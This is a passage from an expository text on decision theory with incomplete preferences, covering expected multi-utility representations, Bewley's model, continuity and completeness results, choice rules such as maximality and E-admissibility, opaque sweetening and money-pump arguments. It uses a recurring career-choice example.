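Von Neumann and Morgenstern had doubts about completeness themselves. According to McCarthy, Mikkola and Thomas (2021), in *Expected utility theory on mixture spaces without the completeness axiom*, they envisaged replacing the single utility number with a list of numbers but did not develop the idea. Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok (2004), in *Expected Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom*, proved the theorem that most later work uses. It covers lotteries over a compact set of outcomes, such as any finite set or all sums of money from 0 to 100 euros. The axioms are:

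- **Preorder.** The relation ≽ is reflexive and transitive.
- **Independence.** Mixing two lotteries with the same third lottery, in the same proportion, does not change how they compare.
- **Closedness.** If lotteries p₁, p₂, … converge to p, lotteries q₁, q₂, … converge to q, and each pₙ is at least as good as the corresponding qₙ, then p ≽ q.

A relation satisfies these axioms if and only if there is a set U of continuous utility functions such that p ≽ q exactly when the expected utility of p is at least that of q for every function in U. The axioms omit von Neumann and Morgenstern's completeness requirement and use a somewhat stronger form of continuity. Danan, Gajdos and Tallon (2014), in *Harsanyi's aggregation theorem with incomplete preferences*, note that under these axioms the relation is complete exactly when a single function is enough. They credit the version for finitely many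 outcomes to earlier work by Lloyd Shapley and Manel Baucells.

The proof is geometric. For finitely many outcomes, it goes roughly like this:

1. Think of p − q as the change in probabilities when the agent swaps q for p. Independence implies that whether a change is favourable does not depend on where it starts. If p − q = p′ − q′, then ½p + ½q′ is the same lottery as ½p′ + ½q. So p ≽ q holds if and only if ½p + ½q′ ≽ ½q + ½q′, which is the same comparison as ½p′ + ½q ≽ ½q′ + ½q, and this holds if and only if p′ ≽ q′.
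2. The size of the change doesn't matter either, because mixing p with q shrinks the change without affecting the ranking. The favourable changes therefore form a cone, which contains every positive multiple of each of its members. Transitivity makes the cone convex, since two favourable changes in a row add up to a favourable change. Closedness of the preferences makes the cone closed.
3. A utility function assigns a number to every change, namely the resulting gain or loss in expected utility. The changes that involve no loss form a half-space, meaning everything on one side of a flat surface through zero.
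4. A closed convex cone is the intersection of all the half-spaces that contain it. Each half-space provides one utility function, and p ≽ q holds exactly when p − q lies in all of them.

With the outcomes A, A+ and B, all changes lie in a plane, because the changes in the three probabilities sum to zero. The favourable changes form a wedge, and the two weightings correspond to its two edges. With four outcomes, the cone can be round, and then no finite set of functions is enough to represent the relation. If the relation is complete, then for every change, either the change or its reverse is favourable. The cone is then a half-space, unless the agent is indifferent between everything, which is why one function is enough. *Coordinate-Free Utility Theory* (Aryal, 2025) uses a similar cone, built from favourable trades of one option for another, for finite sets of options without lotteries.

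Different sets of functions can represent the same preferences, although the cone is unique. Two sets do so if and only if they generate the same functions when we allow multiplying by positive numbers, adding constants, adding functions together and taking limits. So we can add the weights (0.5, 0.5) to the example without changing any preference, but adding (0.7, 0.3) would change some. Under the original weights, a career with scores (6, 0) has totals of 2.4 and 3.6, so the agent prefers A. The new weights give this career 4.2 and A only 3, so the agent would no longer rank the two.

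*Coalitional Expected Multi-Utility Theory* (Hara, Ok and Riella, 2015) suggests thinking of the functions as an agent's "rational selves", who must all agree before she has a preference. This is useful, but her preferences don't determine how many selves she has, because two weightings together represent the same ordering as those two plus the infinitely many weightings between them. Her preferences also don't determine how strongly each self feels. Multiplying every total in one column by 100 changes no preference, so comparing the size of A's advantage in one column with B's in the other is meaningless.

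### Exact tastes and uncertain probabilities

The agent choosing a career knows what each one offers but not how to weigh it. Gaps can also arise when an agent knows what she wants but not how likely she is to get it. Bewley (1986), in *Knightian Decision Theory*, modelled this by dropping completeness from a version of Savage's theory due to Francis Anscombe and Robert Aumann, in which each state leads to a lottery with known chances. (He also added an assumption about how such an agent chooses, which is a separate matter.) The agent has one utility function u and a set P of probability distributions over states. For acts f and g,

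f ≽ g exactly when Σ p(s)u(f(s)) ≥ Σ p(s)u(g(s)) for every p in P,

where the sums run over all states s.

Suppose a bet is worth 10 in state 1 and 0 otherwise, and the agent thinks the probability of state 1 is between 0.3 and 0.6. The bet's expected value is then between 3 and 6. She ranks the bet above a sure 3 and below a sure 6, but she does not rank it above, below or equal to a sure 4.

Summarising each act by its range of expected values loses information. A second bet, worth 9 in state 1 and 0 otherwise, has a range of 2.7 to 5.4, which overlaps the first bet's range. But the first bet is better at every probability in the set, so Bewley's agent prefers it. Manzini and Mariotti (2008), in *On the Representation of Incomplete Preferences over Risky Alternatives*, use intervals of utility instead of single numbers. In an interval order, one option is better only if its whole interval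 lies above the other's, so these two bets would be unranked.

Uncertain tastes and uncertain beliefs have similar mathematics, but they leave different pairs unranked. Ok, Ortoleva and Riella (2012), in *Incomplete Preferences Under Uncertainty*, call them "indecisiveness in tastes" and "indecisiveness in beliefs". Bewley's agent has a single utility function, so she can rank any two lotteries with known chances, but she may be unable to rank a bet on state 1 against a lottery that gives the same prize with a known chance of 45 per cent. An agent with one probability distribution and several utility functions can rank the bet against the lottery, because the prize has higher utility than nothing under all her utility functions, but she may be unable to rank A against B. Ok and colleagues give a partial completeness condition that, together with independence and continuity, characterises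 the two models jointly.

An agent may be undecided about both her probabilities and her utilities. In *Subjective Expected Utility With Incomplete Preferences*, Galaabaatar and Karni (2013) represent her by a set of pairs, each containing a probability distribution and a utility function. She considers f at least as good as g exactly when f's expected utility is at least as high as g's for every pair. Bewley's model and the model with one probability distribution are special cases.

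It matters which probabilities go with which utilities. Suppose an act leads to career B in state 1 and to career A otherwise, and the alternative is a certain career with scores (5, 5), which has a total of 5 with either weighting. The act's expected totals are:

| Probability of state 1 | Weights (0.4, 0.6) | Weights (0.6, 0.4) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 5.4 | 4.6 |
| 0.6 | 4.8 | 5.2 |

If all four combinations count for the agent, her ordering has a gap. But suppose she follows two advisers, one who cares more about pay and thinks state 1 unlikely, and another who cares more about fulfilment and thinks it likely. Then only the 5.4 and the 5.2 count, and she prefers the act. A modeller who recorded her range of probabilities and her range of weights separately would miss this preference.

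An ordering can also be state-independent, treating all states alike, even if none of the functions representing it is. Suppose one function puts lemonade above cocoa in hot weather and cocoa above lemonade in cold weather, and another does the reverse. The agent then leaves the two drinks unranked whatever the weather, so an observer would see no sign that her tastes depend on it. Duarte (2026), in *An Incomplete-Preference Quantum Anscombe—Aumann Representation*, therefore imposes state-independence on each function separately.

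### Requiring only some of the probabilities to agree

A modeller can instead say that f ≽ g when at least one probability distribution in the set, rather than every one, gives f at least as high an expected utility as g. Ehud Lehrer and Roee Teper called these justifiable preferences. They are complete, but they can violate transitivity. If the probability of state 1 is again between 0.3 and 0.6, the agent is indifferent between the bet and a sure 4, and between the bet and a sure 5, although she prefers 5 to 4. Replacing "every" with "some" therefore gives up transitivity instead of completeness, and the small-improvement argument implies that we must give up one of them.

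Nakamura and Yanagita (2025), in *Partially rational preferences under ambiguity*, study a family that includes both models. An agent with generalised Bewley preferences has several sets of probability distributions, and f ≽ g when every distribution in at least one set gives f at least as high an expected utility as g. Suppose the agent has two advisers, each supplying one set. Adviser A puts the probability of state 1 between 0.3 and 0.5, and adviser B puts it between 0.4 and 0.6. By A's set, any sure amount from 5 upwards is at least as good as the bet, and by B's set, the bet is at least as good as any sure amount up to 4. The agent therefore cannot rank the bet only against sure amounts between 4 and 5, whereas under Bewley's rule, applied to the whole range from 0.3 to 0.6, she cannot rank it against those between 3 and 6.

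If the advisers' ranges do not overlap, for example 0.3 to 0.4 and 0.5 to 0.6, the second adviser accepts the bet over any sure amount up to 5, and the first accepts any sure amount from 4 upwards over the bet. The agent is then indifferent between the bet and every amount from 4 to 5, which violates transitivity.

Nakamura and Yanagita compare this rule with its mirror image, under which f ≽ g when every set contains at least one distribution that gives f at least as high an expected utility as g. With the overlapping ranges, the mirror-image rule makes the agent indifferent between the bet and every amount from 4 to 5, where the original rule left a gap. They show that generalised Bewley preferences are complete exactly when some collection of sets represents them by the rule that f ≽ g if f passes either test. Requiring f to pass both tests corresponds to a weak form of transitivity: if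 a sure x is at least as good as an act and the act is at least as good as a sure y, then x is at least as good as y. An agent whose preferences are complete and satisfy this weak transitivity averages the results of the two tests, so in the example she values the bet at exactly 4.5.

Hara and colleagues had earlier found a similar structure for tastes. They show that a collection of sets of utility functions can represent any reflexive relation over lotteries that satisfies independence, even one that is incomplete, intransitive and discontinuous. One lottery is at least as good as another when every set contains a function that gives the first at least as high an expected utility as the second.

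### How continuity can rule out gaps

Hara and colleagues describe continuity as a basic regularity condition that nobody can test. For incomplete preferences, though, it matters a great deal which continuity condition the modeller chooses. Two natural ones are:

- **Weak preference survives limits.** If options X₁, X₂, … converge to X and each is at least as good as Y, then so is X. The same holds if each is at most as good as Y.
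- **Strict preference survives small changes.** If X ≻ Y, the agent also prefers every option close enough to X to Y, and prefers X to every option close enough to Y.

If preferences are complete, these conditions are equivalent, because X ≻ Y just means that Y is not at least as good as X. Schmeidler (1971), in *A Condition for the Completeness of Partial Preference Relations*, proved that if a preorder satisfies both conditions on a connected space, and the agent strictly prefers something to something else, then the preorder is complete. A space is connected if no set of options, other than the empty set and the whole space, is both open and closed. One way to prove the theorem is as follows:

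1. Suppose X ≻ Y. The options that are strictly better than Y or strictly worse than X form an open set, and the options that are at least as good as Y or at most as good as X form a closed set. These are the same set, because anything indifferent to Y is strictly worse than X, and anything indifferent to X is strictly better than Y. Since this set is not empty, it must contain every option.
2. Suppose there is a gap between V and W. By step 1, V is better than Y or worse than X. Suppose it is better than Y. Applying step 1 to V and Y shows that W is either better than Y or worse than V. The gap rules out the latter, so W is better than Y too.
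3. The options strictly worse than both V and W form an open set, and the options at most as good as both form a closed set. These are also the same set, because an option indifferent to V and at most as good as W would make W at least as good as V. But this set contains Y and not V, which is impossible in a connected space. If V is worse than X instead, the same argument works with better and worse swapped.

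Giarlotta and Watson (2020) argue that the topology, which determines which options count as close, depends on the ordering. They restate the theorem with a topology derived from the ordering.

The theorem does not rule out gaps in the ranking of three flats, since a finite list of separate options is not connected. The set of lotteries is connected, because we can move gradually from one lottery to another by changing the probabilities. Dubra (2010), in *Continuity and Completeness under Risk*, proves a version for lotteries over finitely many outcomes. Given transitivity, independence and at least one strict preference, any two of completeness, the Archimedean axiom and a form of the first condition restricted to mixtures of lotteries imply the third. Under the Archimedean axiom, if p ≻ q, then mixing a small enough chance of any other lottery r into p still gives something better than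 q. A modeller who adds both continuity conditions for convenience has therefore implicitly assumed completeness.

The expected multi-utility theorem keeps the first condition and gives up the second. Suppose a career C scores (3, 8). Its totals are 6 and 5, and A's are 6 and 4, so the agent prefers C to A. Now consider a lottery with a one-in-a-million chance of B and C otherwise. The lottery's expected total is slightly below 6 with the first weights but still above 4 with the second, so the agent does not prefer the lottery to A and has a gap between them.

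The modeller could avoid this by counting one career as strictly preferred to another only if its total is higher with both weightings. But careers with scores of (3, 8.1), (3, 8.01) and so on would then all be strictly preferred to A, while their limit, C, would not be. The two approaches differ only at the edges of gaps, so we are unlikely to learn which is right by observing a few choices.

### When there are infinitely many outcomes

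Continuity has been a problem in this area from the start. Aumann (1964) published a correction to his own paper because one of its theorems was false as stated. The theorem holds if finitely many linear functions define the ordering, or under a stronger continuity assumption.

McCarthy and colleagues investigate how strong the continuity assumption must be for a multi-utility representation. Mixture continuity requires weak preference to be preserved in limits only along straight lines, as when probability shifts gradually from one lottery to another. Together with independence, this is enough if the space of lotteries has countable dimension, as it does when there are finitely many outcomes. But every space of uncountable dimension has a preorder that satisfies both conditions and has no expected multi-utility representation. In such a case, the cone of favourable changes is closed along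 every line, but some change outside the cone lies in every half-space that contains it. That change is therefore favourable according to every candidate utility function, although the agent does not consider it favourable.

This answers a question that Dubra and colleagues left open. If there are infinitely many outcomes, their theorem would be false with mixture continuity in place of closedness. McCarthy and colleagues could not determine whether an intermediate condition is enough, namely that the lotteries at least as good as any given lottery form a closed set, and so do those at most as good. But they show that mixture continuity is enough if the agent's preferences also satisfy "countable domination", which roughly means that there is a countable list of improvements such that every other improvement is at most finitely many times as large as one on the list.

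The theorem also assumes that the set of outcomes is compact. Hara and colleagues note, citing work by Özgür Evren, that without this assumption the utility functions may have to be discontinuous.

For many practical purposes, a modeller can avoid these problems by describing outcomes more coarsely. Lotteries over all sums of money between 0 and 100 euros form a space of uncountable dimension. Rounding to whole cents leaves 10,001 outcomes, and mixture continuity is then enough.

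## Choosing once from an incomplete ordering

An incomplete ordering does not by itself determine what an agent may choose. Take the careers A, A+ (A with a pay rise) and B again. If we say that one option beats another when the agent strictly prefers it, A+ beats A, and because of the gaps between B and the other two, there are no other wins. Six rules give these results:

| The agent may choose… | From {A, B} | From {A, A+, B} |
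|---|---|---|
| an option at least as good as all the others | Nothing | Nothing |
| any option that nothing beats (maximality) | A or B | A+ or B |
| an option that some admissible utility function puts first | A or B | A+ or B |
| an option that nothing beats and that no chain of indifference links to a beaten one (strong maximality) | A or B | A+ or B |
| the status quo, here A, unless something beats it | A | A+ |
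| an option that nothing beats and that itself beats something | Nothing, or either if she must choose | A+ |

### Options that nothing beats

Choosing an option at least as good as all the others works well when the ordering is complete. If the ordering is incomplete, this rule can exclude every option, but Bradley (2015), in *A Note on Incompleteness, Transitivity and Suzumura Consistency*, argues that when two options are incomparable, it should normally be permissible to choose either. Sen (1997), in *Maximization and the Act of Choice*, points out that people may have to choose before they have finished judging. He favours maximality, which requires only that no available option be better than the chosen one.

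If the agent's strict preferences contain no cycle, maximality permits at least one option from any finite menu. It satisfies alpha, because an option that nothing beats on a large menu is also unbeaten on any smaller menu drawn from it that includes the option. But it violates beta, which requires that if two options are both choosable from a small menu, then either both or neither are choosable from a larger menu that contains it. The agent may choose A or B from {A, B}, but once A+ is added, she may still choose B but not A. Bradley thinks this is right, since A+ gives her a reason to reject A and no reason to reject B.

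The drawback of maximality is that it may permit almost every option. Suppose there are eleven careers with fulfilment and pay scores of (10, 0), (9, 1) and so on through to (0, 10), and the weight on fulfilment may be anywhere from 0.4 to 0.6. The agent has a gap between every two careers, so she may choose any of the eleven.

Nishimura and Ok (2018), in *Preference Structures*, narrow the choice by adding a second ranking. The first ranking contains the comparisons the agent is sure of and may have gaps. The second is complete and records what she would pick from each pair, however hesitantly. She discards every option that is surely worse than another, then uses her hesitant picks to choose among the rest. The two rankings must be consistent, so if she would pick A over B, she must also be willing to pick A+ over B. Her hesitant picks may still form a cycle, and if all the remaining options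 are in it, she may choose any of them. The incomplete ordering doesn't reveal these picks, so the modeller also has to find out what they are.

### Options that some utility function puts first

The philosopher Isaac Levi proposed a stricter rule, E-admissibility. Ties aside, an option is unbeaten if, for each rival, some admissible utility function ranks it above that rival, and the function can differ from rival to rival. E-admissibility requires a single admissible function that ranks the option above all its rivals, as *Decision-Making with Belief Functions* (2018) explains for the case of uncertain probabilities.

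Evren (2012), in *Scalarization Methods and Expected Multi-Utility Representations*, illustrates the difference with an academic, Klaus, who is booking a restaurant for a guest whose tastes he doesn't know. With illustrative numbers, his two utility functions are:

| Restaurant | If the guest prefers vegetarian food | If the guest prefers meat |
|---|---|---|
| Vegetarian | 1 | 0 |
| Mixed, but not as good | 0.4 | 0.4 |
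| Steakhouse | 0 | 1 |

Klaus has a gap between every two restaurants, so maximality permits him to choose any of the three. But the mixed restaurant is never best, because either the vegetarian restaurant or the steakhouse scores at least 0.5 however he weights the two columns.

Tossing a coin between these two also scores 0.5 in each column, so it beats the mixed restaurant. Evren proves a general result for the kind of preferences he studies. If we count weighted averages of admissible functions as admissible too, the options that some admissible function puts first are exactly those that remain unbeaten when the agent can also randomise over the menu. If the numbers are von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities, they already reflect Klaus's attitude to risk, so wanting to be sure of an acceptable dinner gives him no further reason to reject the coin toss.

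E-admissibility has two drawbacks. First, pairwise comparisons no longer determine what is permissible. Klaus may choose the mixed restaurant when the only alternative is the vegetarian one, or when it is the steakhouse, but not when all three are available. Second, the rule can permit an option that another beats, if the two tie under some weighting. For example, career C, which scored (3, 8), beats A but ties with it when fulfilment has a weight of 0.4, so the agent may choose A. Evren avoids this by letting ties block a strict preference, so that the agent no longer prefers C to A. Evren considers this a reasonable trade-off for a rule that lets an economist find all the permissible choices by maximising one function at a time.

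A quicker rule compares only ranges of totals, as in an interval order. The ranges for A and A+ overlap, so this rule would not eliminate A. *Decision making under uncertainty using imprecise probabilities* (2018) suggests using it as a filter before applying one of the stricter rules.

### When indifference is not transitive

Strong maximality is Bradley's own proposal. It differs from maximality only if the agent's preferences violate transitivity, which he thinks is too much to ask of an agent with gaps. In his example, a teacher has a range of marks for each of three students:

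| Student | Maths | English |
|---|---|---|
| Ann | 80–90 | 60–70 |
| Bob | 56–65 | 66–75 |
| Carol | 75–85 | 55–65 |

The teacher considers one student better than another in a subject only if their ranges do not overlap. Ann is better than Bob at maths and their ranges overlap in English, so the teacher ranks Ann above Bob. Carol is better than Bob at maths but worse at English, so the teacher ranks them equally. Ann's and Carol's ranges overlap in both subjects, so the teacher leaves them unranked. Transitivity would require her to rank Ann above Carol. Bradley thinks she may do so but doesn't have to.

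If the teacher has to pick one student for a prize, maximality permits Ann or Carol. Bradley objects that Carol is exactly as good as Bob, whom the teacher must reject, so she should reject Carol too. Under strong maximality, the agent removes every option ranked below another, then every option indifferent to a removed one, and so on until there is nothing more to remove, which here leaves only Ann.

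The procedure always leaves at least one option on a finite menu if and only if the preferences are Suzumura consistent. The lawyer who is indifferent between the clarinet and the law, both with and without a pay rise, violates this condition because her preferences form a loop. She removes the law without the rise, then the clarinet, then the law with the rise, leaving no options.

As with Klaus, pairwise comparisons are not enough. The teacher may choose Carol when the only alternative is Ann, or when it is Bob, but not when all three are available. The example also depends on her treating Bob and Carol as equals. Because they have opposite strengths, this looks more like a gap in her ranking than a tie, and if it is a gap, nothing rules out choosing Carol from the three.

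### Keeping the status quo or choosing nothing

Bewley assumed that an agent keeps what she has unless she prefers an alternative. Suppose the expected value of a bet is somewhere between 3 and 6. She will pay at most 3 to buy the bet and won't sell it for less than 6, so at any price in between she keeps whichever she started with, the money or the bet.

This inertia rule gives a definite answer where maximality permits several, and over a series of offers it stops the agent from ending up with something worse than she started with. But it makes her choice depend on what she already happens to have. Two people with the same preferences and the same menu can choose differently because one of them already held the bet. The rule also excludes some good options. If the agent has A and could switch to A+ or B, the rule permits only A+, even though she prefers neither A nor A+ to B. And it does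 not help someone with no status quo among her options, such as a student choosing a first career.

Gerasimou (2012), in *Asymmetric Dominance, Deferral and Status Quo Bias in a Theory of Choice*, distinguishes inertia from deferral. Someone who keeps her current insurance policy when offered another shows inertia by choosing the status quo, while someone without insurance who cannot decide between two policies, and so buys neither, is deferring. In his model, the agent chooses an option only if nothing beats it and it beats something else on the menu. If no option qualifies, she defers. In another version of the model, where she has to choose, she may take any option when none qualifies.

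Gerasimou represents deferral as an empty set of choices rather than as an extra option called "none of these". Suppose the agent chooses an option only if she prefers it to everything else on the menu. If she prefers w to x and y but has a preferential gap between w and z, she chooses w from {w, x, y} and defers on {w, z}. If "none of these" were an option, she would seem to prefer w to it on the first menu and it to w on the second, although her preferences have not changed.

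Gerasimou's rule is meant to explain behaviour, and it predicts the attraction effect, in which adding an inferior version of one option makes people more likely to choose that option. From {A+, B}, the agent either defers or may take either career. Adding A makes A+ the only choice, because she prefers A+ to A but does not prefer B to anything available. The rule is less convincing as a standard of rationality because it violates alpha. From {A, A+, B, B+}, where B+ is B with a pay rise, she may choose A+ or B+. Without A, she may choose only B+, even though she would not have chosen A.

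### A sweetened gamble

Risk creates a harder problem, which Hare (2010), in *Take the sugar*, introduced and which philosophers call opaque sweetening. A fair coin determines the agent's career under either of these gambles:

| Gamble | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | A | B |
| Sweetened | B+ | A+ |

She has a gap between A and B+ and another between B and A+, so however the coin lands, she does not prefer one gamble's prize to the other's. But suppose the pay rise adds one point, so that A+ scores (0, 11) and B+ scores (10, 1). Every admissible weighting then favours the sweetened gamble. With a weight of 0.4 on fulfilment, the sweetened gamble has an expected total of 5.6 and the plain one 5. With a weight of 0.6, the totals are 5.4 and 5.

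Hare's version has two closed boxes, one containing A and the other B, and the agent sees someone add a dollar to the right-hand box. Hare gives two arguments for taking that box. First, the dollar is a reason to take it, and she knows of no reason to take the other. Second, if there were only one box, equally likely to contain A or B, she would obviously have to take it with the dollar rather than without, and her chances of getting each prize are the same in the two-box case. Hare leans towards a theory he calls prospectism, which permits a gamble only if it has the highest expected utility under some way of filling in the gaps in the agent's preferences. Prospectism therefore requires her to take the box with the dollar.

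In *Decision theory for agents with incomplete preferences*, Bales, Cohen and Handfield argue that she may take either box. They defend Competitiveness, the principle that an option is permissible if, in every state, its outcome is no worse than that of any alternative. Refusing the dollar gives a worse outcome in both states when there is one box, but in neither state when there are two. Hare also presents an argument for this view: if she looked inside the boxes, she would have no preference, and surely she may defer to her better-informed self.

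Bales and colleagues give a counterexample to the argument that the dollar is the only relevant reason. After a fire, a charity offers a woman two boxes. A coin toss determines which box contains a voucher for a suit shop and which contains one for casual clothes. The right-hand box also contains a dollar. If the coin lands heads, the casual voucher is in the left-hand box and the charity adds a suit to each box. She would much rather have a suit and casual clothes together than anything else, and only the left-hand box can give her both. Each item is equally likely to be in either box, except for the dollar, so counting reasons item by item favours the right-hand box. That is the wrong answer because the items interact. This is a good objection to the argument from reasons, but it does not affect the argument from expected utility, which evaluates whole outcomes.

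Bales and colleagues also object that prospectism requires taking the dollar only if the odds are exactly even, whereas with one box the odds don't matter. This is true if the agent's gaps can be filled in any coherent way, since the difference in value between A and B could then be much larger than the value of the dollar. But if her weights have limits, prospectism also requires taking the dollar at some other odds. In the career example, every weighting favours the sweetened gamble as long as the probability that it leads to A+ is between 0.35 and 0.6.

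### Stochastic dominance with gaps

Francis and Gustafsson (2025), in *Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences*, defend the sweetened gamble without using utilities. One gamble stochastically dominates another if, for every possible prize, it is at least as likely to yield something at least as good as that prize, and for some prize it is more likely to do so. For A and B, the chance of getting something at least as good as each is one half under either gamble. For A+ and B+, the chance of getting something at least as good as each is one half under the sweetened gamble and zero under the plain one. So the sweetened gamble dominates.

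They reply to the argument about the better-informed self with a simpler case. One gamble gives A+ on heads and A on tails, and another gives A on heads and A+ on tails. The agent should be indifferent between them now, even though she knows she will not be once the coin has landed. So she cannot adopt every attitude she knows she would have with full information, and defenders of the argument need to explain why "no preference" is one she can adopt.

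Someone might instead say that a state should count as neutral when the agent has no preference between its outcomes, so that only the remaining states matter. This leads to a cycle. Suppose three states are equally likely:

| Gamble | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| F | A+ | B | A |
| G | A | A+ | B |
| H | B | A | A+ |

F is better than G in state 1 and there are gaps in the other two states, so the agent would prefer F to G. In the same way she would prefer G to H and H to F, although all three gambles offer the same chances of the same prizes. Competitiveness does not produce this cycle, but a stronger principle that Bales and colleagues find plausible does when the agent chooses between two gambles at a time. It requires her to choose a competitive option whenever some options are competitive and others are not.

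Francis and Gustafsson's positive argument uses transitivity and Savage's sure-thing principle, which lets the agent ignore states in which two gambles have the same outcome. They call an agent coin-flip indifferent between two prizes if she does not care which one she gets on heads and which on tails. The argument goes as follows:

1. If one prize is at least as good as another in every respect the agent cares about, she is coin-flip indifferent between them. For example, it makes no difference to her whether she gets an apple on heads and poison on tails or the reverse.
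2. If she is coin-flip indifferent between X and Y, and between Y and Z, then she is coin-flip indifferent between X and Z.
3. Poison is worse than an apple or an orange in every respect, so she is coin-flip indifferent between the apple and the orange, even if she has a gap between them.
4. Let A be the apple and B the orange. Then A on heads and B on tails is as good as B on heads and A on tails. The sweetened gamble improves on the latter in both states, so by transitivity it is better than the plain gamble.

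The proof of step 2 uses three equally likely states and writes each gamble as a list of prizes, one for each state. It changes (X, Z, Y) to (Y, Z, X), then to (Z, Y, X), then to (Z, X, Y). Each change swaps two prizes between which the agent is coin-flip indifferent, so by the sure-thing principle she is indifferent to the change. By transitivity, she is indifferent between (X, Z, Y) and (Z, X, Y). Both gambles give Y in the third state, so ignoring that state shows that she is indifferent to swapping X and Z in the other two.

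Anyone who permits either gamble must therefore give up transitivity, the sure-thing principle or step 1. Rejecting step 1 is awkward, because the agent would have to care, in at least one of the two comparisons, which side of the coin brings the poison. Someone who shares Allais's preferences already rejects the sure-thing principle, so the argument will not persuade her, though she may have other reasons to accept stochastic dominance.

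In the career example, permitting either gamble amounts to letting the agent's weights depend on the coin. If the weight on fulfilment is 0.4 on heads and 0.6 on tails, the plain gamble has an expected total of 6 and the sweetened one 4.5. If the weights are reversed, the totals are 4 and 6.5, so she has a gap between the gambles. These weights might describe someone who will decide how much pay matters only after the coin lands. But the toss has no bearing on how much pay matters, so it is hard to see why she should give up a higher expected salary, with the same expected fulfilment, to leave that decision open.

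*Of marbles and matchsticks* (Lederman 2023) gives a case where following the utilities is harder to accept. Mira collects marbles and matchsticks, and values each additional one as much as the last. She is offered a gamble on a fair coin. On heads she would gain four matchsticks and lose two marbles, and on tails she would gain four marbles and lose two matchsticks. She doesn't prefer either result to what she has now. But on average she gains one marble and one matchstick, so every way of weighting marbles against matchsticks favours the gamble.

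In Hare's puzzle, the sweetened gamble offers A+, which is better than one of the plain gamble's prizes, but Mira's gamble offers nothing she prefers to what she has. Lederman's first reaction is that preferring it would be baseless. He then shows that she must prefer it if her preferences satisfy independence and she values a gamble involving only marbles, or only matchsticks, at its average. Francis and Gustafsson accept this kind of preference. They compare a job offering $160,000 and 35 days of holiday with an even chance of either $100,000 and 55 days or $200,000 and 5 days. The gamble averages $150,000 and 30 days, so someone who values money and holiday linearly would presumably prefer the certain job, even if she cannot rank it against either of the gamble's possible jobs.

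## Checking the ordering over a sequence of choices

An ordering that causes no trouble in a single choice may still leave the agent worse off over a series of choices. Money pumps test for this, but they count against her preferences only if they work even when she knows the whole series of offers in advance.

### A cycle and a ten-cent fee

In *Money-Pump Arguments*, Gustafsson describes a coffee drinker who cannot taste the difference between one lump of sugar and two, or between two and three. When she can't taste a difference, she prefers less sugar. But she can tell one lump from three, and she prefers three because she has a sweet tooth. If A, B and C are cups with one, two and three lumps, then A ≻ B ≻ C ≻ A.

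Suppose she has A. Someone offers her C in exchange for A and ten cents, then B in exchange for C and ten cents, then A in exchange for B and ten cents. If each new cup is worth over ten cents more to her than the one she holds, she accepts all three offers and ends up with A again, 30 cents poorer. After a hundred rounds, she would have lost 30 euros.

To get from this story to the conclusion that her preferences are irrational, we need several assumptions:

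- **Margins.** She prefers each cup to the next by enough to pay some fee.
- **Fixed preferences and outcomes.** Her preferences don't change during the series, and the cup she ends with is the same outcome as the one she started with, apart from the money.
- **Isolation.** She judges each offer as if it were the last.
- **Unexploitability.** It is irrational to pay knowingly for what one could have kept for free.
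- **No luck.** If some possible situation would force an agent with certain preferences to be irrational, those preferences are irrational everywhere. It therefore doesn't matter how likely she is to meet an exploiter.

The weak point of the argument is the assumption that she considers each offer in isolation. If she knows what is coming, she can work backwards from the last offer, which she would accept. At the second offer, she is therefore choosing between ending up with A, 30 cents poorer, and keeping C, only ten cents poorer. She prefers C, so she stops there. At the first offer, she is choosing between keeping A and paying ten cents for C, and she takes C. She has paid for something she prefers to A, so nobody has exploited her.

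### Pumps that survive foresight

Exploiters can respond by changing the order of the offers. An older money pump repeated each offer the agent refused, up to three offers in total, and reasoning backwards from the last offer led her to accept every trade. But the argument relied on her predictions about what she would do after a mistake, and it failed if she expected to choose badly again.

Gustafsson and Rabinowicz avoid this problem in *A Simpler More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight* (2020). The coffee drinker again starts with A, and accepting any offer now ends the series:

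1. She can pay ten cents to keep A and receive no more offers.
2. If she refuses, she can swap A for B.
3. If she refuses again, she can swap A for C or keep A.

She would take C at the last offer. Her choice at the second offer is therefore between B and C, and she would take B. Her choice at the first is between B and A minus ten cents, and she prefers A minus ten cents. She therefore pays ten cents for a cup she could have kept by refusing every offer.

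This argument doesn't require her to trust herself after a mistake. Suppose she could reach all three offers without making a mistake. She would then be thinking clearly at the last offer and take C, so refusing B would have been a mistake, which contradicts the supposition. Similarly, if she could reach the second offer without a mistake, she would take B there, so refusing to pay at the first would have been a mistake. Her only choice that isn't a mistake is therefore to pay immediately. Gustafsson shows that adding more offers at the start can raise the price above a million dollars, provided that a small uniform change in her wealth doesn't affect her preferences.

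Some philosophers object that money pumps prove too much, because an infinite series of offers seems to exploit even someone who prefers more money to less. Each offer she accepts gives her more money, but if she accepts them all, she has to return everything and pay a fee. Gustafsson replies that she cannot be rationally required to accept them all. If she were, she could foresee this at the first offer and would refuse it. She may miss out on some money, but her preferences don't force her to pay the exploiter.

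Agents can also violate transitivity without a cycle of strict preferences. An example is the lawyer who is indifferent between the clarinet and the law, with or without a 1,000-euro pay rise in the law, but prefers the law with the rise to the law without it. If any fee breaks a tie, she prefers the law without the rise to the clarinet with a small fee. If that fee is small enough, she prefers the clarinet with it to the law with the rise and a 200-euro fee. She also prefers the law with the rise and the 200-euro fee to the law without the rise, since she is still 800 euros better off. These three preferences form a strict cycle, so an exploiter can use the same series of offers.

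This kind of argument supports Suzumura consistency, which the lawyer's preferences violate, without assuming completeness. The argument for full transitivity assumes completeness, so Gustafsson first has to show that gaps in an agent's preferences are irrational.

### One gap and one fee

Take careers A and B again, with a weight of either 0.4 or 0.6 on fulfilment and the rest on pay. Each fee reduces pay by one point.

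| Option | Fulfilment, pay | Total with weights (0.4, 0.6) | Total with weights (0.6, 0.4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (0, 10) | 6 | 4 |
| A− | (0, 9) | 5.4 | 3.6 |
| A−− | (0, 8) | 4.8 | 3.2 |
| B | (10, 0) | 4 | 6 |
| B− | (10, −1) | 3.4 | 5.6 |

The agent prefers A to A−, A− to A−−, and B to B−. She has a gap between every version of A and every version of B. Gustafsson assumes that gaps are symmetrical in the sense that if a gap remains after a small loss on one side, it also remains after some small loss on the other.

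In the simplest test, the agent can keep A or go on to a choice between A− and B. She may go on, because B is no worse than A, and then take A−, because it is no worse than B. She has then paid for what she could have kept for free. But she could just as well take B, in which case the exploiter has swapped B for A and collected no fee.

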